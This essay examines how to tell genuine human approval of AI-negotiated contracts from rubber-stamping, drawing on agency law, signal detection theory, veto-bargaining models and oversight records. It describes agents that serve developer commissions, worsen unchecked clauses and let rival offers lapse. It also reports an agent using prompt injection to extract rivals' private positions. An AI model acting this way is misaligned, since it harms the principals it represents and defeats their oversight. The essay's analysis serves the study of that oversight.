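# Measuring whether human ratification of AI-negotiated agreements is genuine

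## What it means for a person to ratify an agreement that an AI negotiated

Ratification is a principal's approval of a negotiated agreement, which makes the agreement binding on that principal. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone negotiates, such as a company, a tenant, a trade union or a state. Lawyers, diplomats and union officials have long negotiated deals that their principals must then approve, and AI systems now do some of this work. A negotiating agent is an AI system that negotiates for a principal and brings back proposed terms. The principal's approval may be a real decision or a formality, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

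In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small bakery asks an AI agent to arrange a new flour contract. The agent negotiates with the mill's agent and returns with a 30-page supply contract and a half-page summary, which lists a 4 percent cut in the price per tonne and a three-year term. The summary omits a clause on page 22 that lets the mill adjust the price every quarter, and another on page 27 that renews the contract for three more years unless the bakery gives notice at least six months before the term ends. The owner reads the summary, thinks 4 percent is decent, and clicks "approve".

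### Genuine and rubber-stamp approval

Ratification is genuine when the principal's approval depends on the terms, so that they would probably have refused or changed materially worse ones. If the principal would have approved whatever the terms said, the approval is a rubber stamp. Let P(yes | t) be the probability that the principal approves terms t. Approval is genuine to the extent that P(yes | t) falls as t gets worse by the principal's own standards. For a rubber stamp, P(yes | t) stays at or near 1 however bad the terms are.

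The test does not depend on how the principal reaches the answer. An owner who never opens the contract but pays a lawyer to read it passes, provided that the lawyer's warning would have stopped the owner from signing. An owner who refuses every third contract on a whim fails, because those refusals have nothing to do with the terms. An owner can also pass on one clause and fail on another. The bakery's owner would presumably have balked at a price rise of 20 percent but would have approved almost anything in the renewal clause on page 27, so the same click genuinely ratified the opening price and merely rubber-stamped the renewal.

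Nobody can tell from a single approval whether the person would have rejected a bad contract. If the contract is good, a careful reader and someone who clicks without reading will both approve it and leave the same record.

### Four conditions for a genuine answer

A person's decision to ratify an agreement depends on its terms only if the person has the power to refuse, has access to the material facts, gives them attention, and has a tolerable alternative if the deal fails. If any of these conditions is missing, the person could ratify worse terms.

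A person has the power to refuse an agreement only if saying "no" has an effect. If the agent has already placed the first order, or if the contract takes effect unless someone objects, the final click to approve decides little. Legal defaults also matter a good deal. Deborah DeMott's *Ratification*, a comparison of national rules, describes two opposite defaults. In German law, the other side may demand that the principal declare whether it ratifies, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law counted silence as ratification, though a later version reversed this. A principal who fails to respond through inattention would therefore be bound under the early European rule but not under the German one.

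Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, has developed the condition of access to the material facts further than the other conditions for ratification. Its main American statement is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 with DeMott as its Reporter, or chief drafter. Section 4.06 covers ratification without knowledge of material facts, and Judge Ikuta (2018) applied it for the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*. Under the general rule set out in the opinion, a ratification made without knowledge of the material facts does not bind the principal, unless the principal went ahead aware that this knowledge was missing. In that case, a man who had received an unlawful text message advertising payday loans sued three lenders and two marketing companies,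 arguing that they had ratified the messages by accepting the customer leads that came from them. One of the companies, Click Media, had an agency relationship with the sender, but the court held that it had not ratified the messages because it did not know that they were unlawful and knew nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

Other texts state the requirement more strictly. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events. *Section 198 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* similarly invalidates a ratification by a person whose knowledge of the facts is "materially defective".

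The exception for knowing ignorance is important for AI-negotiated agreements. In an example Ikuta takes from the Restatement, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies the agent's purchase of it without an inspection. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal has assumed that risk. Similarly, a bakery owner who approves a 30-page contract after reading a half-page summary knows that most of it is unread. The owner would have a better argument if the summary had said that the contract contained nothing else of importance. By this reasoning, a knowing rubber stamp still binds, because the legal test is whether it is fair to hold the principal to the approval, not whether the approval depended on the terms.

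With an AI agent, some material facts are not in the contract. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. Under section 8.06 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent who wants the principal's consent to such a conflict of interest must generally disclose every material fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. A bakery owner could closely read a 30-page contract with a mill and still not know that the agent had a reason to prefer that mill.

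Of the conditions for ratification, the law is most lenient about attention. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Diana Stern and Greenwood, discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted. The act lets a customer reverse an erroneous transaction if the AI agent provided no means to prevent or correct the error, and a company cannot contract out of this rule. If the company does add a step for review and correction, it can argue strongly that a customer who had the chance to fix the error and did not has ratified the transaction. It can make this argument whether or not the customer looked, because the argument rests on the opportunity to review. Companies therefore have a legal reason to add an approval button even if they expect nobody to read what they are approving.

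Finally, the principal needs an alternative to the agreement. An owner with a week's flour left and no other supplier may study every clause before approving, but would have approved worse terms too. Agency law partly recognizes this problem. DeMott observes that a principal may ratify only to avoid a greater loss, and cites a Restatement example in which an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal in effect treats the loan as its own by filing a claim in the bankruptcy, but the agent remains liable, so the forced approval has less than its usual effect, at least between principal and agent.

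DeMott also compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can look for better terms elsewhere before deciding. The option has little value if every rival offer has lapsed, and in an AI-run negotiation the agent may have let them lapse. Refusing is harder still because most legal systems do not let a principal ratify in part, which would hold the other side to a contract it never agreed to. The bakery's owner cannot keep the 4 percent discount and strike out only the clause on page 27. Changing the clause means reopening the negotiation and perhaps losing the discount.

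### Whether the law would call this ratification

In its strict legal sense, ratification validates an act that the agent had no authority to perform. An AI agent that returns with a draft for approval has not exceeded its authority. The broader sense, in which a parliament ratifies a treaty or union members ratify a pay deal, fits the bakery's case better.

More fundamentally, DeMott argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that an AI system is not an agent in the common-law sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) recounts the argument that agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty, remains under the principal's control and is liable for losses, so it must have assets of its own. An AI system is not a person and has no legal capacity, however independently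 it operates. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

If this is right, then strictly speaking nobody can ratify what an AI did, because the Restatement defines ratification as the affirmance of a prior act "done by another", and a tool does not count as "another". In *Kristensen*, four of the five defendants escaped liability on the related ground that the sender of the messages was not their agent and did not purport to be. On this view, the bakery's owner would be using software to make a contract with the mill. Section 4.06 would then protect the owner only by analogy, and the owner would have to rely on general contract law. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, reaches a partly similar position for Europe, treating the AI as a technical means of expressing a person's will but also applying the rules on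 mandates, so that the user is bound only within the authority given. The usual grounds for attacking consent, such as mistake, fraud and duress, remain.

Other scholars make more use of agency law. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. One can learn from the doctrine in these ways and still accept DeMott's narrow point, which is a warning against selective borrowing. The rule on imputed knowledge shows why that warning matters. Agency law charges a principal with notice of material facts that the agent knows. Mik notes that, if applied to AI, the rule could mean that the user counts as knowing everything the system knows. The bakery's owner might then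 count as knowing about page 27 because the agent had negotiated it, and so meet a requirement of real knowledge without having any.

This makes the legal status of an approval weak evidence of its quality, but the four conditions still describe how a genuine answer comes about.

### AI negotiation in late 2026

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents at scale to negotiate binding terms with their suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The article describes a volume of deals that no human team could manage. This makes human approval harder to rely on, because a company without enough people to negotiate the contracts is unlikely to have enough people to read them all closely.

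Consumer products are at an earlier stage. Walmart introduced AI shopping agents with purchase approvals in October 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*), though shopping is simpler than bargaining over terms. Rida distinguishes four degrees of delegation, from an agent that completes nothing without the user's explicit "yes" to one that compares, books and pays across several services. Only the lowest degree guarantees ratification. At higher degrees, users increasingly consent by setting limits beforehand, such as a spending cap or a list of approved services.

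Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, appears to be considering at what point users should give that consent. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that the company was consulting law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations, from haggling over goods to seeking a better salary offer. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, writes that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents. The company has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

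An agent that asks for approval at every step lets the user object while other offers are still open, but frequent requests use up the attention the user needs to consider each one. If the agent asks only at the end, the user sees a finished agreement and has the most to lose by refusing it. A mandate signed before the bargaining starts avoids both problems, but the user must then decide without knowing the terms.

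Recent experiments suggest that a principal who sees only the final agreement may miss what shaped it. In September 2026 Anthropic had 201 employees swap books through AI agents. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also care about everyone getting a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one produced a gain six times as large. In an earlier Anthropic trial, Project Deal, participants did not notice the difference that a stronger model made. Some of the cooperative agents in the book swap accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, 2026). A user who saw only the book would not have known about the concession.

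Hostile tactics can be just as hard to see. PYMNTS reports that in an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one high-performing agent used prompt injection (text that another model mistakes for instructions) to make opposing agents reveal their private negotiating positions. If the mill's agent had done this to the bakery's, the owner would have seen a 4 percent discount and no sign that 8 percent had been possible.

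### What approval is for, and how to measure it

Approval is often a person's last chance to change an agreement that software has negotiated for them. If the approval is genuine, people can delegate the bargaining and still have a say in the result, and an agent that predicts they will refuse bad terms has an incentive to negotiate better ones. If the approval is a rubber stamp, the person is legally responsible for terms they had no influence over. It may even do harm by reassuring regulators who look for "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions.

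Since the counterfactual is out of sight, researchers and auditors have to rely on indicators, of which there are five main kinds:

- Rejection and amendment rates are the shares of proposed agreements that the ratifier refuses, or whose terms change because of the ratifier.
- Review time is how long the ratifier spends on the terms before answering.
- Comprehension scores measure how well the ratifier can answer questions about what the terms say.
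- The catch rate for planted terms is the share of known bad clauses, which a tester has slipped in, that the ratifier refuses or corrects.
- The surprise rate is the share of approved terms that the principal later says were unexpected and unwelcome.

Few studies have looked directly at people ratifying AI-negotiated agreements. Most of the evidence on these indicators comes from legislatures, courts, unions, consumer contracts and people who approve the actions of AI agents in other kinds of work. Each differs from the bakery in a way that matters. For instance, a legislator votes in public and has staff to read the bill, and a consumer who accepts a website's standard terms usually has no agent to send back for better ones.

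## Why a low rejection rate can mean either careful review or none

The rejection rate is the easiest of the five indicators to measure, because any firm that logs its approvals can calculate it, but it is hard to interpret. When a board or a parliament almost never rejects a proposal, critics call it a rubber stamp, and defenders answer that nobody dares to bring it a bad one. A low rejection rate is consistent with both explanations. Part of the ambiguity is arithmetic, and the rest arises because negotiators adjust their proposals to the people who must approve them.

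### Three ratifiers with the same record

Suppose the managers of a firm refused 19 of the last 1,000 agreements that an AI agent brought them. Call a proposal bad if a manager who fully understood it would refuse it or insist on changes, and for simplicity count a demand for changes as a refusal. The rejection rate, r, then depends on three quantities:

- b is the share of proposals that are bad.
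- h is the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that the ratifier refuses.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable proposals that the ratifier refuses.

Every refusal falls on either a bad proposal or an acceptable one, so

r = b × h + (1 − b) × f

The value of b depends on the agreements the agent brings, while h and f describe the ratifier. Very different combinations of these three values can give the same r. The table shows three ratifiers who each decide on 1,000 agreements.

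| Ratifier | b | h | f | Bad ones refused | Acceptable ones refused | Total refused | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 1 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 19 | 9.8 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 |

Three ratifiers can each refuse about 1.9 percent of proposals for different reasons. The vigilant ratifier has a good agent and catches nine in ten of its few bad proposals. The random ratifier has an equally good agent but refuses proposals at random without reading them, so its approval is a rubber stamp. The weak ratifier has an agent that brings ten times as many bad proposals, and it catches only one in ten of them. As a result, it approves about 90 times as many bad agreements as the vigilant ratifier.

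An auditor who checked whether the 19 refusals were justified could identify the random ratifier, because almost all of that ratifier's refusals were of acceptable deals. The same check would not separate the vigilant ratifier from the weak one, since about half of each one's refusals were justified. The auditor could tell those two apart by checking a random sample of approved agreements. A sample of 50 would contain four or five bad ones on average if the ratifier was weak, and most likely none if the ratifier was vigilant. Checking approvals works only if the auditor can recognize a bad term that the manager missed.

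### Sensitivity and response bias

A ratifier can raise the catch rate by getting better at telling bad proposals from acceptable ones, or by rejecting more proposals overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people who look for faint signals in noise, such as radar operators and radiologists, separates these two causes. It assumes that each proposal makes the ratifier suspicious to some degree, that bad proposals raise more suspicion on average, and that the ratifier rejects a proposal when suspicion passes a threshold. In the standard version, suspicion follows a separate bell curve for each kind of proposal, and the two curves are equally wide.

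Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the ratifier cannot tell bad agreements from acceptable ones, and a positive c means the ratifier leans toward approving.

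The vigilant ratifier has a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of 0.5. The random ratifier has a d′ of 0. The weak ratifier has a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of 1.8, which means they are poor at spotting bad terms and lean strongly toward approval. If the firm orders the weak ratifier to refuse more, their threshold will change, but they will be no better at telling bad proposals from acceptable ones. To catch 90 percent of the bad proposals, they would also have to refuse about 59 percent of the acceptable ones, and the firm would soon withdraw the order.

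The theory fits some kinds of review better than others. A manager who reads a price clause and wonders whether the price is too high has some suspicion. The bakery's owner never reached page 27, so they had no suspicion about the renewal clause, and changing the threshold would not have helped them catch it. For terms like this, the catch rate depends mostly on how often the ratifier reads the page.

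### When the agent anticipates a refusal

So far b has been a fixed property of the agent, but an agent that its developer has trained or instructed to get deals approved will avoid terms it expects the ratifier to refuse. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. One of his examples was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who could recall public opinion forcing the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Crowe took this to mean the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to each move, and so rarely had to reverse one.

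Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, formalized this idea in what is now known as the setter model. It describes an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs local voters to approve it. The superintendent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law sets in advance.

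The model also works with one ratifier. Suppose the bakery's owner is choosing how much flour to receive each month, measured in tonnes above or below what the bakery needs. The owner's ideal is 0. If the owner refuses a new contract, the existing one continues to deliver 4 tonnes too few, so the status quo is −4. The agent's developer earns a commission on every tonne and has tuned the agent to aim for a surplus of 6. The owner dislikes a surplus as much as a shortage of the same size, so any amount from −4 to 4 is at least as good as the existing contract. The agent proposes 4, the acceptable amount closest to 6, and the owner approves.

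*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a review of the research that grew out of this model, gives the general solution. If the status quo q lies below the ratifier's ideal p, p lies below the proposer's ideal c, and nobody can override a refusal, the proposer offers the smaller of c and 2p − q. Here c is 6 and 2p − q is 4, so the proposer offers 4. The owner never refuses anything, but without the owner's power to refuse, the bakery would have ended up with 6 surplus tonnes instead of 4. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it.

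The owner's approval meets the definition of genuine ratification because a proposal of 5 would have failed. But the owner is no better off than under the old contract, since a surplus of 4 is as bad as a shortage of 4. The agent gets the whole benefit of the deal. Genuine ratification guarantees only that an agreement is no worse for the owner than no agreement.

How much the veto protects the owner depends on the old contract. If the old contract were only 1 tonne short, the owner would accept a surplus of at most 1 tonne. If it were 7 tonnes short, the owner would accept a surplus of up to 7, and the agent would propose its own ideal of 6, as it would without the veto. If the old contract already delivered 2 tonnes too many, no proposal could please both sides, and the agent would bring back nothing. The rejection rate is zero in all three cases, although the veto greatly limits the agent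 in the first and third and has no effect in the second.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, and if it is bad enough, a majority will pass a budget that every voter would like to cut. They also show that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them. If all taxes need voter approval, the fallback is no service at all, and officials can use that threat to win approval for a very large budget. In their model the law sets the fallback, whereas an AI agent can worsen it by letting other offers lapse.

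The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the ratifier will accept, makes one proposal and faces no rival. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that it imposes an "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Allowing more proposals matters little when there is one ratifier. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that, if both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds there are. Voting bodies are more vulnerable to repeated proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a proposer who can make one proposal after another, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. Under conditions that hold in many kinds of policy choice, the proposer always gets their favorite outcome, whatever the starting point and however sophisticated the voters. A union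 committee that votes on a series of drafts from an AI agent may therefore end up approving a result that a single careful official would have blocked.

The agent also adapts to the ratifier's habits, including the bad ones. If the bakery's owner checks only the tonnage and the price, the agent's anticipation of that review improves those two terms but not the renewal clause on page 27. An agent that gains from renewals may even make that clause worse in exchange for concessions the owner will notice. A single catch rate for the whole contract would hide the difference between the terms the owner checks and the terms the owner skips.

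### Why refusals can peak at middling vigilance

A simple assumption puts anticipation into the identity. Let b₀ be the share of bad proposals that the agent would bring if nobody checked them, and suppose that this share shrinks in proportion to the catch rate:

b = b₀ × (1 − h)

The rate at which the ratifier refuses bad proposals is then b₀ × h × (1 − h). This rate is zero when h is 0, because the ratifier catches nothing, and when h is 1, because the agent makes no bad proposals. It is highest at h = 0.5. The figures below are per 1,000 agreements, with b₀ at 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01.

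| Catch rate h | Bad proposals brought | Total refused | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 18 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A ratifier who catches everything refuses about as many agreements as one who catches nothing. The row for h = 0.9 describes the vigilant ratifier from the earlier example. That ratifier's agent may have been good only because someone was checking it. If the ratifier stopped reading, b would drift from 0.01 back toward 0.1.

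Refusals of bad proposals do not always peak at h = 1/2. If the agent reacts more sharply, so that b = b₀ × (1 − h)^k with k above 1, the peak is at h = 1/(1 + k), which is 0.25 when k is 3. If the agent does not react at all, refusals rise steadily with vigilance. So whether a higher rejection rate is good news depends on how strongly the agent adapts, which the approval record does not show.

The agent also takes time to adapt. Suppose a ratifier who has been catching 10 percent of bad proposals starts to catch 90 percent. Refusals jump from 18 to 90 per 1,000, then fall to 19 as the agent learns. An auditor who saw only the fall might mistake fatigue for success, because a ratifier who started out strict and then grew tired would produce almost the same fall, from 90 to 18, with the agent no better than before.

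The agent responds to the catch rate it expects, which may differ from the real one. A manager with a reputation for strictness could stop reading proposals and still receive good ones for some time. A careful new manager can receive bad proposals if the agent has learned from a careless predecessor.

### Why anyone refuses at all

If agents always anticipated correctly what ratifiers would accept, nobody would ever refuse. Ratifiers do refuse, at rates that vary widely between institutions, and research on American presidents offers several explanations. Unlike Congress facing a president, an agent is supposed to be on its principal's side, so these explanations apply only to the extent that the agent's aims differ from the principal's or the agent misunderstands what the principal wants.

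Cameron and McCarty's basic explanation is incomplete information, meaning that the proposer does not know how much the ratifier will tolerate. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the bakery's owner is easygoing, with an ideal of 0, or strict, with an ideal of −2 because the storeroom is small. With the status quo at −4, an easygoing owner accepts a surplus of up to 4 and a strict one accepts nothing above 0. If the agent proposes 0, both will approve. If it proposes 4, an easygoing owner approves and the agent gets 4 tonnes more than it would have by proposing 0. A strict owner rejects the proposal, which leaves the old contract in place and the agent with 4 tonnes less than it would have had by proposing 0. Proposing 4 is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a strict owner is below one half, the same threshold that Cameron and McCarty's formula gives.

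Suppose the same agent serves many bakeries. If 30 percent of the owners are strict, it proposes 4 to every owner, and the strict ones refuse. If 60 percent are strict, it proposes 0 to every owner, and nobody refuses. The rejection rate falls from 30 percent to zero because more owners are strict, and the easygoing ones now get the amount they wanted.

In this model, refusals become more likely as the expected gap between the two sides' ideals grows. A low rejection rate may therefore also mean that the agent's aims are close to its principal's. The principal can reduce the uncertainty by saying in advance what it will refuse. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* analyzes how presidents use threats as well as vetoes to win concessions from a hostile Congress, and Cameron and McCarty report strong support for the prediction that Congress concedes more after a veto threat. Similarly, an owner who tells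 the agent at the outset never to accept automatic renewal may never need to refuse a contract.

Some ratifiers refuse an acceptable proposal to get a better one. Suppose the agent offers the easygoing owner a surplus of 3 tonnes, which is better than a shortage of 4. If the owner refuses anyway, the agent may conclude that the owner is strict and come back with 0. Refusing is worthwhile as long as the risk that the talks collapse is below 75 percent. Cameron and McCarty call such a refusal a strategic veto. The identity counts it as a false alarm because the proposal was acceptable, but only a ratifier who has thought hard about the terms would make it. The theory also predicts fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session, when there is no next offer to improve. Because an AI agent can reopen talks easily, strategic refusals may be more common with AI agents than with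 human ones.

Other refusals are meant for an audience. In the "blame game" model of Groseclose and McCarty, which Cameron and McCarty describe, Congress sends the president a bill he will veto in order to show voters that his views are extreme. Neither side misjudges the other. Two findings support the model. Presidents' approval ratings tend to fall after vetoes, and a study by Gilmour found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes, which would be unlikely if vetoes came from miscalculation. A firm that wants to impress a regulator has a similar motive to refuse a few agreements visibly, and these refusals would reveal little about how its managers treat the other agreements.

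People also refuse out of resentment. In laboratory ultimatum games, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Cameron and McCarty note that players sometimes reject stingy offers that would leave them better off than refusing, and that proposers offer more than the theory predicts. A surplus of 4 would leave the bakery's owner exactly as badly off as before, and the owner might well refuse it on principle. An agent that expected this would have to offer something better.

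### Control and neglect that look the same

Political scientists faced the same ambiguity when they asked whether Congress controls federal agencies. Many concluded that the agencies ran themselves, because Congress rarely held oversight hearings, looked only briefly at agencies' budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran (1982) answered that the same facts fit tight control. Hearings take time and effort, and Congress may keep them as a "club behind the door" that it needs less often the more the agencies fear it. Their longer follow-up paper, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), tests the two hypotheses against each other. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, from an online archive of graduate students' notes, describes an independent bureaucracy and a dominated one as usually "observationally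 equivalent", meaning that both theories predict the same observable record.

Weingast and Moran addressed this problem by checking whether the agency's choices changed when its overseers' preferences did. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and measured the views of its Senate oversight subcommittee using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, gives legislators. They found that between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

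On their account, even the clash of 1979, when senators attacked the FTC in public hearings, fits the theory of control. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating dropped from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The commission was still pursuing many cases that the old subcommittee had favored. In terms of the identity, b rose sharply because the ratifier's standards had changed faster than the agent could follow. A burst of refusals can therefore come from a change in the overseer's standards rather than from an inattentive overseer starting to pay attention.

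Terry Moe's 1987 critique attacked both the logic and the statistics. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, which carries a warning that the notes may be inaccurate, Moe argued that the theory shows how Congress could control agencies without showing that it does. Agencies also answer to several principals at once. In the FTC's case, President Nixon appointed two successive chairs to clear out patronage appointees and make the agency active, while Congress largely went along. If so, the agency's choices could have moved with the subcommittee's views without being caused by them. Wikisum adds that the statistics in the 1983 paper had serious problems and that Weingast and Moran later redid them with a coauthor. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003) objects more broadly that assuming congressional dominance hides how often the executive acts on its own.

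The dispute did not restore the old view that rare hearings prove neglect, and later work made visible activity harder to interpret. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, point out that Congress may be most visibly active when it has failed to direct an agency, so frequent oversight may be a sign of weakness. They therefore asked federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus how much influence Congress and the White House had over policy, and 2,225 of 6,690 responded. The more committees were involved with an agency, the less influence Congress had relative to the White House. One explanation they discuss is that each committee leaves the work to the others, which could also happen at a firm that requires five managers to approve each contract. However, *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that hearings do change what agencies do, because they carry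 an implicit threat of legislation. Congress may therefore need to hold hearings occasionally to maintain that threat.

AI agents make one part of this problem easier because a firm can often rerun a simulated negotiation with the same agent, with and without the approval step, which was not possible with the subcommittee in the 1970s. If the agent proposes 4 when it expects a ratifier and 6 when it does not, the veto affects its proposals. The firm could also vary the owner's stated preferences to see whether the proposals follow them. This is the FTC test without the rival explanation that another principal was responsible. However, these tests measure what the agent expects of the ratifier, so the results will look just as good if the ratifier has stopped reading and the agent has not yet found out.

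### What approval records leave out

An approval record gives the auditor r, which leaves three unknowns in one equation. More records make the estimate of r more precise but don't help the auditor estimate h. Even if r is 0.019 and the auditor knows that 1 percent of proposals are bad, h could be anything from 0 to 1. A ratifier who catches no bad proposals would produce that record with a false-alarm rate of 1.9 percent, and one who catches them all would produce it with a rate of 0.9 percent.

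The rejection rate does limit the catch rate, because b × h cannot exceed r, so h cannot exceed r/b. If independent evidence shows that 10 percent of proposals were bad, a ratifier who refused 1.9 percent of all proposals caught at most 19 percent of the bad ones and approved at least 81 bad proposals per 1,000 reviewed. A low rejection rate can therefore prove that review is weak when bad proposals are common, but it cannot prove that review is good, because any catch rate is possible if b is low enough.

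To go further, an auditor needs information about which proposals were bad. Independent experts could grade samples of both the refused and the approved agreements. This gives b, h and f, where h is the share of bad proposals that were refused. Grading becomes expensive when review is good. About one in every 981 agreements that the vigilant ratifier approves is bad, so experts might read thousands of contracts to find a handful of misses.

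The alternative is to raise b by a known amount, which an auditor can do by planting bad terms in some contracts. The identity is equivalent to r = f + b × (h − f), so if the ratifier's behavior stays the same, the change in r divided by the change in b equals h − f. Planted terms also let the auditor measure h directly. The test has to cover different kinds of clause, since a ratifier may catch nearly every bad price and no bad renewal terms. It also has to include acceptable contracts, because the auditor needs f to calculate d′, and a manager who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

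Even together, h and f do not measure how much the ratifier improves the agreements, because part of the improvement happens before any proposal arrives. The auditor also needs b₀, the share of the agent's proposals that would be bad if nobody checked. If b₀ is 0.1, the vigilant ratifier refuses only 9 bad proposals per 1,000 but prevents 99 bad agreements, because the agent drops the other 90 before proposing them.

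## Voting records: how often legislatures, courts, boards and union members reject or amend

Courts, parliaments, company boards and trade unions have kept records of their decisions for decades, and some of those records cover changes as well as refusals. A change can reveal more about a ratifier than a refusal does, because a manager can refuse a contract without opening it, while whoever cuts a renewal clause from three years to one must know that the clause exists. However, that person may not have been the ratifier.

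Of these ratifiers, union members and the legislatures that approve treaties are most like the bakery's owner, because they decide on agreements that somebody else negotiated for them. Courts authorizing surveillance and parliaments voting on bills are judging other kinds of proposals. Their records are useful mainly for working out how to measure a ratifier's influence, and are little help in judging what rate of rejection or amendment would be normal.

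### A court that approves 99 percent of applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorizes US government surveillance for national security. It sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. In 2013 critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 percent of the government's requests.

The court's presiding judge replied in two letters to senators that the official approval rate covers only final applications (Walton, 2013). The government normally submits a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a decision. A court attorney checks it against the statute, often phones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the attorney passes on to the government. The government can then add information, change its request, ask for a hearing,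 file the application as it stands, or drop it. Suppose the government proposes 1,000 applications, drops 30 after learning that the judge would refuse them, and wins approval for the other 970. The official approval rate would be 100 percent, even though the judge in effect refused 3 percent of the proposals.

The court refused fewer than one in 100 final applications, but it had also begun to count changes. Walton reported that between July and September 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters before the court involved substantive changes that resulted from its own questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors.

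The second figure is closer to an amendment rate, but it combines changes to the authority the court granted, such as a shorter period of surveillance, with changes only to the information the government provided. Adding facts to support the same surveillance does not change its terms, even if the judge would have refused without them. Walton also conceded that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it, since most of the exchanges were informal. The court collected the numbers itself, over three months, while it was being criticized as too lenient. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, called the data "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to.

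The letters also say that the court's staff talk to government lawyers by phone every day and meet them anywhere from once a month to two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that this leaves the court open to the charge of working too closely with the lawyers. The same phone call can help the court get a request narrowed and lead both sides to settle into a shared idea of what is acceptable. Counting calls or meetings cannot separate these two effects.

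Walton cited ordinary criminal wiretaps as a comparison, for which judges follow a similar process. From 2008 to 2012, judges declined to authorize only five of 13,593 wiretap applications. Near-total approval is therefore not unique to a secret court. It may be common wherever professional applicants know the standard and can test a draft before filing, but approval rates could also be this high if both groups of judges were lax.

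### Who wrote the amendment and who caused it

The problem of credit is easier to see in the British Parliament because every amendment has a named proposer. Dixon and Jones (2017) note in *Every picture tells a story* that the government proposes the vast majority of the amendments that Parliament agrees to. Taken at face value, this suggests that ministers revise their own bills and Parliament plays little part.

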